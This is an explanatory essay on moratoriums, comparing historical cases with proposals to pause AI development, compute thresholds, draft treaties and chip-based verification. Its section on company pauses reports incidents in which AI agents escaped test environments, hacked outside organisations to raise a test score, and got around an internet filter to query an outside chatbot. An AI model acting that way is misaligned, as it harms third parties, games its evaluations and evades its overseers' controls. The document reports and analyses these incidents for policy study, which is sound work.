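| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | No | Free to resume | Fairly low | A small research field | Small | Colleagues | Safety rules replaced it |
| Risky virus research, 2014–17 | Only on US-funded work | Exemptions, other funding | Fairly low | A few specialised laboratories | Moderate | The US government | Review procedure replaced it, but the dispute continues |

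Enforcement authority explains the end of the driftnet fleets and Japan's retreat in the late 1980s well. The strongest evidence against it is the pauses in nuclear testing that began in the 1990s. Neither the United States nor Russia has openly tested a weapon since, though nobody had the authority to punish them for testing. Each may have held back because it feared what the other would do. That would fit the formula, but it doesn't support the claim that a moratorium needs an enforcer.

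Authority over only part of an activity may also not be enough. US rules from 1975 required an ethics board to review proposals for federally funded research on human embryos. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980, so no proposal could pass, and the rules became a moratorium by neglect. Herzog and Parson note that private and state money later kept research on human embryonic stem cells going despite the federal restrictions.

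Downs and colleagues suggest that governments rarely create stronger penalties because leaders expect that they will sometimes want to break the trade rules themselves, when a recession or an influential industry makes it worthwhile. So they agree to penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow an occasional breach. The right to object in the whaling convention serves a similar purpose.

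Low stakes seem a better general explanation, since dumping waste, splicing genes a few months early and testing one more American bomb were all worth fairly little. Whaling fits less well, because Japan and Norway subsidised the hunt rather than give it up. Counting national pride or coastal jobs as stakes could explain this, but if stakes can include anything, they can't be measured separately from behaviour. We would be inferring how much a state had to gain from whether it stopped. Chayes and Chayes likewise object that explaining all compliance by interests is circular.

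A moratorium with few actors has fewer governments to persuade and watch, and Barrett's result is another reason to expect small numbers to help. Downs and colleagues add that a group might do better to exclude states likely to defect often, so the rest can agree on and enforce stricter rules. But only three governments took part in the test pause of 1958, and it lasted less than three years. A small group may be more exposed to a single outsider, as those three were to France. Only three countries still hunt whales commercially, yet they haven't been easy to stop.

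Changed values are hard to rule out as a reason some moratoriums hold. Even Downs and colleagues concede that new ideas, technology and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, although governments know little about how to cause such changes. Human cloning may be an example. After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. Several scientific societies adopted five-year moratoriums. Attempts to pass a federal ban and agree on an international convention failed, yet nobody has credibly demonstrated cloning a baby. Moral revulsion probably contributed, but so did the risk of deformities, and few people had much to gain.

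The driftnet moratorium is the strongest evidence against the idea that moratoriums hold because values change. Taiwan and South Korea had a strong commercial reason to comply, and there is little sign that their governments had come to think driftnets wrong. The votes on executions show a different weakness in this explanation, since values have changed in much of the world but mostly not in the governments that still execute people.

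Each explanation fails in at least one important case, partly because a small gain from defection and a credible penalty can substitute for each other. Nothing in the table was enough to stop governments that thought they needed the activity for their security, as the Soviet Union did in 1961 and India and Pakistan did in 1998. Many of those that did stop had another way to get what they wanted, such as catching squid with hooks, storing waste on land or checking old bombs with computer models. These alternatives lower the gain from defection without anyone having to detect or punish a breach, so they may be the most reliable support a moratorium can have.

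### Earlier comparisons and the limits of the method

Lieberman, Gray and Groom compared just two moratoriums, on whaling and on genetically modified crops in the European Union. The European pause hardly needed enforcement, because companies could not market a new crop until European governments had approved it. In 1999 twelve member states, enough to block approval, announced that they would suspend further authorisations until stricter rules were in place. The first approval under the new procedures came in 2004. By contrast, a government does not need other countries' approval to execute someone.

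Herzog and Parson borrow from the three scholars the idea that a moratorium can act as a truce, in which both sides give up their most aggressive tactics. They think the European pause did this, because attacks on crop trials later declined, while confrontations over whaling continued at sea. The contrast is suggestive, but two cases can't show whether the moratorium or something else calmed people down. Herzog and Parson also suggest that the two sides may simply have been exhausted by 2004.

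Many more possible cases are technologies that states considered but did not build. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up work on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Governments have started or seriously considered more than thirty nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

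People probably underestimate how often this happens, because existing weapons are much more memorable than cancelled projects. They may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. These are good reasons to be less fatalistic about dangerous technologies, but few of the decisions were moratoriums. Governments often stopped because a project was expensive, officials were fighting one another or another weapon did the job better. Some of the unbuilt technologies really wouldn't have worked, so giving them up required no restraint. The list shows that states don't build everything they can imagine, but it is weaker evidence that they would keep an agreement not to build something they all wanted.

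Comparisons of known moratoriums have a selection problem. Herzog and Parson found only states adopting bargaining moratoriums, but they suspect that this pattern may result from their choice of cases. The nine cases in the table are also there because people wrote about them. Moratoriums that succeeded quietly and proposals that no government took seriously may have left few records or none.

The cases are also not independent. The collapse of the Soviet Union helped to end its nuclear tests, exposed its radioactive dumping and would probably have ended its whaling whatever the rules were, so one political upheaval improved the record of three moratoriums. Downs and colleagues face the same difficulty with the deep arms cuts agreed around that time. They cannot tell how much those treaties changed without knowing what the Soviet Union would have built if it had survived. The United States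 supplied the main penalty against both whaling and driftnets, so those two cases are better evidence of American trade power in the late twentieth century than of how sanctions work in general.

Nine cases are too few to isolate the effect of each of the seven or more characteristics that might matter. The judgements about gain are especially doubtful, because it is easy to decide that an activity wasn't worth much after a state has given it up. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the moratorium, either.

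The table also includes no new technology that was already making a lot of money and that rival militaries wanted. AI fits that description, so counting how many past moratoriums held would be a poor way to estimate whether one on AI would hold.

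## What an AI moratorium would forbid and whom it would bind

No government has agreed to a moratorium on AI development. Some advocates have proposed a halt of six months, others one of several decades, and others a halt only when a model fails a safety review. They also disagree about which activity should stop.

Most proposals concern training, in which a developer builds an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its answers. The developer then tests the model and may release it to the public.

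### Two public calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to suspend for at least six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't pause quickly.

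This was a risk-management moratorium that set a minimum length but didn't require any particular finding before it could end. It was narrow, since other AI research could continue and people could keep using existing systems. It was also vague. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", but a larger model isn't always more powerful. Outsiders could not have applied the size test anyway, because OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the amount of computing used to train it.

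No major lab announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company in July. Even so, no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, so someone who watched only releases might have concluded that the labs had complied.

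The Future of Life Institute's second call, in October 2025, asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental work. The prohibition would have no time limit and would stay until scientists widely agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported the project. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text.

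This prohibition is a moratorium because it has ending conditions, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls it one. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, instead called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. According to the newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

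The statement probably attracted such a broad coalition because it left the hardest questions open. It does not specify which governments or companies would be bound, or who would decide when scientists agree and how much public support is enough. The second condition also means that the prohibition could continue after scientists were satisfied, if the public still objected to superintelligence for moral or economic reasons. Whaling states complained bitterly when something similar happened to them in the 1990s, but here the condition is stated in advance. The proposal is therefore partly a risk-management moratorium and partly a principled-conflict one.

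### Limiting compute

Turning either call into a rule would require choosing something to measure. Most draft treaties use training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. Training with a lot of compute also takes many specialised chips from a few suppliers, so compute is easier to observe than ideas or intentions.

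The drafters disagree widely about where to set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The lowest is in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't forbid training them.

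The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose staff think superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two limits, much as Parson and Keith did for climate engineering. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring to train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and training below 10²² would be unrestricted.

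The upper limit would make it illegal for a developer to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use models that already existed.

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as programmers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the compute needed to match a model trained today at the upper limit would fall like this:

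| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After a little over four years, any developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today while staying just under the upper limit, and so without permission. The compute needed to match a given model might fall more slowly during a halt, because researchers often need large training runs to find out whether a new method works, but nobody can count on that.

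The parties could keep lowering the limits. Miotti and Wasil propose that they meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and other researchers have suggested a review every couple of months. But each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rule. Scher and colleagues also warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

Training compute also doesn't measure all the work that makes a model useful. Developers improve models after the main training run, and some models give better answers when given more computing time per question. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count this later compute.

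### Limiting research, capabilities or deployment

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden gains in efficiency as well as gradual ones. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Researchers might also find a different approach that needs far less compute.

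The proposed restriction would cover work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would exempt safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a technique that makes one kind of model cheaper to train often works for others. The ban would also have to cover methods nobody has thought of yet, whereas the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 could name the two types of experiment they meant.

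A rule about capabilities would target what people fear more directly. Governments could forbid any model that can, for example, copy itself to other computers or help an amateur make a biological weapon. The threshold proposed by PauseAI, a campaign group, includes models expected to be more capable than GPT-4, but the group acknowledges that developers can't reliably predict capabilities. They may discover that a model is over the limit only after training it.

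The tests are weak as well. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score, and that the British government's AI safety institute says its tests can't certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that failing a test of dangerous ability is fairly good evidence that a model is safe, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be no use to someone trying to make a weapon in a laboratory. Righetti wants tests that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs do better with the model's help.

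Deployment is the easiest activity to see, because a company has to tell customers about a product to sell it. A moratorium on deployment would protect the public from a dangerous product and let developers continue the research needed to make it safer. For gene drives, a similar rule covering only releases seemed a sensible compromise, since caged mosquitoes pose little risk. But AI models can do damage before they are released, during tests that a ban on deployment would not cover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

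A moratorium that begins at public release wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. If the fear is that AI will speed up AI research, such a rule would take effect too late.

### Whom the draft treaties would bind

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

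Their draft starts with an executive council of the United States and China, which could admit other powerful states later. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and would face sanctions if they still refused. A small council should find it easier to adjust the rules as the technology changes, but most countries would have to accept limits they had no vote on. Even the whaling convention, for all its faults, has always given its members a vote on the limits it sets.

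The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues do not specify exactly how it would end. They suggest that researchers should first build a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Governments would also need controls against misuse and a jointly monitored project to continue development cautiously.

These conditions conflict with the scope of the halt. By the draft's own reasoning, the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in very advanced systems, yet researchers couldn't build such systems during the halt to test their solutions. Herzog and Parson identified the same difficulty with climate engineering. Researchers would still have plenty to study, because nobody can fully explain how existing models reach their answers. But a good record with those models might not persuade anyone that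 a much stronger one would be safe.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop much less. Public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit each model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as commercial models, and it would need both the United States and China.

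The conditional treaty is regulation that can produce individual risk-management moratoriums. It could be easier to accept than MIRI's draft, because a government could join it while believing that its own companies would never have to stop. It also leaves more to argue about later. Officials applying MIRI's draft would have to determine whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, while those applying the conditional treaty would have to judge whether a risk is "unacceptable", and American and Chinese officials could honestly disagree about that.

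It matters even more who judges whether a company has to stop. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. The American institute would then decide whether American companies had to stop, and a Chinese one would do the same for Chinese companies. Governments had the same power over their own research whaling, and Japan used it for three decades. Letting foreign experts inspect an AI institute's evidence would constrain it more, but governments may not want to show a rival how their best models work.

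### The staff letter of July 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), a blog post that reproduces it. The signatories believe AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and fear that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

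They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as a request for the ability to brake if necessary. Because the statement does not call for a pause, it has no scope, parties or ending condition to compare with those of the other proposals.

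The text matters because of who signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies also endorsed the text. A count on the first evening, using LinkedIn figures for company size, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares are small, but the staff totals presumably include many people who don't build AI models.

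The signatories disagree about what should come next. One OpenAI employee wrote that companies and countries had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while another opposed stopping. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with, a much smaller group than Scher and colleagues consider necessary. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, so the companies have a practical reason to involve the government, though they could also use the legal risk as an excuse to wait for it to act.

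Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought the statement was too mild. He compared it to engineers praising the commute over a bridge that many of them expected to collapse. Mowshowitz replied that blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures, which is probably true. Mild wording also made the 2018 text on gene drives acceptable to everyone, but that text didn't stop anything.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would be bound | When it would end | Type |
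|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | After six months or more | Risk management |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | With scientific consensus and public support | Risk management and principled conflict |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | The United States, China and, in time, all states | After safety conditions are met, perhaps in decades | Risk management |
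| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Models that auditors find too risky | Member states, including the United States and China | Not specified, presumably when auditors are satisfied | Regulation that can trigger a risk-management pause |
| Staff letter, 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody | None | Preparation |

### Pauses that companies chose

While others debated these proposals, two of the leading companies stopped some of their own work. Axios reported that Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had suspended some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks. The suspension covered only training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing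 GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had triggered it by getting around an internet filter and sending questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web access. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming, but would do so once it was confident, in its own judgement, that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October.

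In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders and had paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released a new model the day after that post.

These pauses show that a large AI company can stop part of its training at short notice and stay in business, which answers the objection that stopping is impractical. They are much weaker evidence about a long halt. The known pauses lasted weeks, covered particular kinds of work and followed failures that the companies needed to fix anyway. A company whose agents are attacking other businesses has good reasons to stop whatever its rivals do. Each company also chose what to pause and decided when it was safe to resume.

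Anthropic's policy better shows how a company behaves when restraint could make it lose its position. In 2023 it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to say it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company is least likely to have such a lead in a close race, when it is also most tempted to neglect safety. The change shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that nobody else can enforce, though it doesn't prove that the 2023 pledge was insincere.

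In September Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company regardless of what other companies did. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Neither promised to slow down alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

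### What governments have agreed to

The US government could bind most of the leading companies, but President Trump has refused to slow them down. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court and does not suspend any AI development.

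Trump went further at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. This seems to rule out every treaty described here while he is in office, unless he changes his mind.

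Trump has been more willing to talk to China. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange was to cover both risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

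Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China planned to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. The two leaders discussed AI there on 19 November, but it is unclear whether that counted as the promised exchange or whether officials also met separately.

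The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would limit how armed forces use AI, but not how powerful a model anyone may build. Each government would also have considerable room to interpret "major".

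*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but adds that Trump said they had not gone into a specific definition of superintelligence. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

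The United States is trying to slow China's AI development without slowing its own. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the aim was to stop other countries from offering such access to Chinese companies. China objected and threatened countermeasures. A shared compute limit would require China to accept controls on the same chips, and it has reason to suspect that any American proposal to limit them is another attempt to stay ahead. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

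## Detecting and punishing breaches of an AI moratorium

No country has accepted an international limit on AI training, but researchers have published a good deal since 2024 on how inspectors could check compliance with one. Nearly all of this work relies on tracking the specialised chips that train advanced models, because somebody has to make, sell, house and power those chips.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors would have to track new chips from the factory, find the chips that people already own, and make sure that no known chip does forbidden work. The paper compares eight proposals and finds that most focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

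Many people who write about verification also want a treaty, so their doubts about verification are more convincing than their confidence in it. Barten co-wrote the conditional treaty that would let auditors stop individual models, and several others work at MIRI, which drafted the strictest proposal.

### Chip production and sales

Advanced AI chips depend on very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record nearly every new chip. Governments could start doing this now, though they would need China's permission to inspect the domestic chip industry it is building.

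Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research institute, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), so even a few hundred thousand chips without a known owner would be a serious gap.

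Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, either. Epoch has traced only 15% of them to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do much better.

A chip could also help prove its own location. A computer at a known place sends it a signal and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add an automated version through a software update. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The bill is meant to stop smuggling and would not cover chips that stay in the United States. A location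 check also can't show what a chip is doing.

### Large data centres and their power use

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit of computing power.

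Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether finding a site with 1,000 chips is feasible, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. Yet their MIRI draft requires countries to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Satellites can reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger. To find smaller ones, the draft relies on sales records, domestic police, whistleblowers and spies.

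A government can use all of these on its own companies, but it is much harder to convince a rival that the government itself has hidden nothing, especially at military sites. Barnett points out that this is a problem even if the sites contain no AI chips, because the rival cannot know that without going in.

### Declared training runs

Under the MIRI draft, anyone who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to show inspectors the code and data and estimate the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors would then need to confirm that the chips were doing what the developer had declared.

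Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe three technical ways to check:

- The chips could keep secure logs of their own work.
- Separate devices could record the data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use, while inspectors repeated parts of the declared run on computers they trusted to see whether the results matched.

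None of these is ready, and according to the working paper, all three are likely to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. H100 chips already count the operations they perform, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and engineers could adapt those counters. But the same paper cites an assessment that on-chip methods are at "low technological readiness", with no working prototypes. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that chips able to withstand a competent government would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they saw no significant progress in the year since that estimate was made.

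For now, human inspectors would have to do much of the verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch them off. A shutdown is easy to check, but it would also stop people from using existing models, which the draft otherwise allows.

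Governments have accepted intrusive inspection before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. But the superpowers were slow to let each other's inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection obstructed arms control during the Cold War, and how the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. A 1987 treaty on missiles let inspectors monitor the perimeter of certain factories, but not go inside. An AI inspector would need to enter buildings full of trade secrets and sometimes military secrets. The paper suggests starting with trial inspections of only the largest sites.

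Even perfect inspection would leave two things unproved. Inspectors can establish that a training run stayed below a limit, but Baker and colleagues stress that this doesn't show whether the limit makes anyone safer. And once a developer has trained a dangerous model, inspectors can't prove that it has deleted every copy. A few chips may be enough to run a model that took tens of thousands to train. A treaty made after such a model existed would therefore have to police the use of AI as well as its development, which would mean monitoring far more computers.

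### Research

Governments would have to monitor people as well as chips to enforce the MIRI draft's limits on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

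Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them nearly ready to use. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but the Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong counterexample. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments badly underestimated it until a senior scientist defected in 1989. His defection shows that a whistleblower can expose a secret programme, but this one had already been running for more than fifteen years.

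A small project would be even harder to find, since a few researchers with ordinary computers can test a new idea. Barnett adds that rules aimed at human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Research would be the hardest to verify of the four things inspectors might observe, and how long a compute threshold stays useful depends on it.

### How quickly a compute threshold loses its force

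Suppose that a certain ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training today, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

10²⁵ ÷ *r*ᵗ

If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold each year, it would drop from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁵ ÷ 243, or about 4 × 10²² FLOP, after five years. If it falls sixfold each year, it would drop to 10²⁵ ÷ 7,776, or about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table also shows when the compute needed would drop below each of the MIRI draft's two limits.

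| Yearly fall | Compute needed after five years (FLOP) | Time until below 10²⁴ (banned above this) | Time until below 10²² (unmonitored below this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The rates are very uncertain. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, so sixfold is near the low end of his range. The sixtyfold rate surely couldn't last five years, since a laptop could then do the whole training run in a few hours.

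Part of the uncertainty comes from having little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one way to estimate the rate directly. Researchers choose a level of ability, select the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. The line can be based on as few as three models, so one unusual model can change the estimate a lot.

Small clusters also become more useful as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so 10²⁵ FLOP would take about twenty years. If the compute requirement fell threefold each year, after five years the same 16 chips could reach the capability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. If it fell sixfold each year, they would need less than a day.

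These figures show how quickly a fixed threshold becomes less effective, but not when someone could train a dangerous model with little compute. People already use models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. If it took 10²⁸ FLOP today, the requirement would drop below 10²⁴ in a little over eight years if it fell threefold each year, and in about five if it fell sixfold.

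If the parties kept lowering the threshold to compensate, they would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could keep tracking new chips and watching known ones as the threshold fell, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the research that reduces how much compute training needs. It recommends combining them with other measures such as legal restrictions, as the MIRI draft does. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would still need more than 10²² in thirty years only if the requirement fell by no more than about a fifth each year. At the threefold rate, it falls by two-thirds each year. So without effective limits on research, a compute threshold might delay AI development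 by several years. A halt lasting decades would depend mainly on the limits on research, which inspectors are less able to check than any other part of the treaty.

### What a country could gain by breaking the moratorium

Whaling was a small business by the time most countries gave it up, and it is smaller now. People in Japan eat roughly 5,000 tons of whale meat a year, which would be worth $150 million at an assumed price of $30 a kilogram.

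AI companies earn hundreds of times as much. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a full-year projection from recent sales, was near $70 billion in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives a similar figure for Anthropic at the end of July. Both figures come from unnamed sources and are unconfirmed. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

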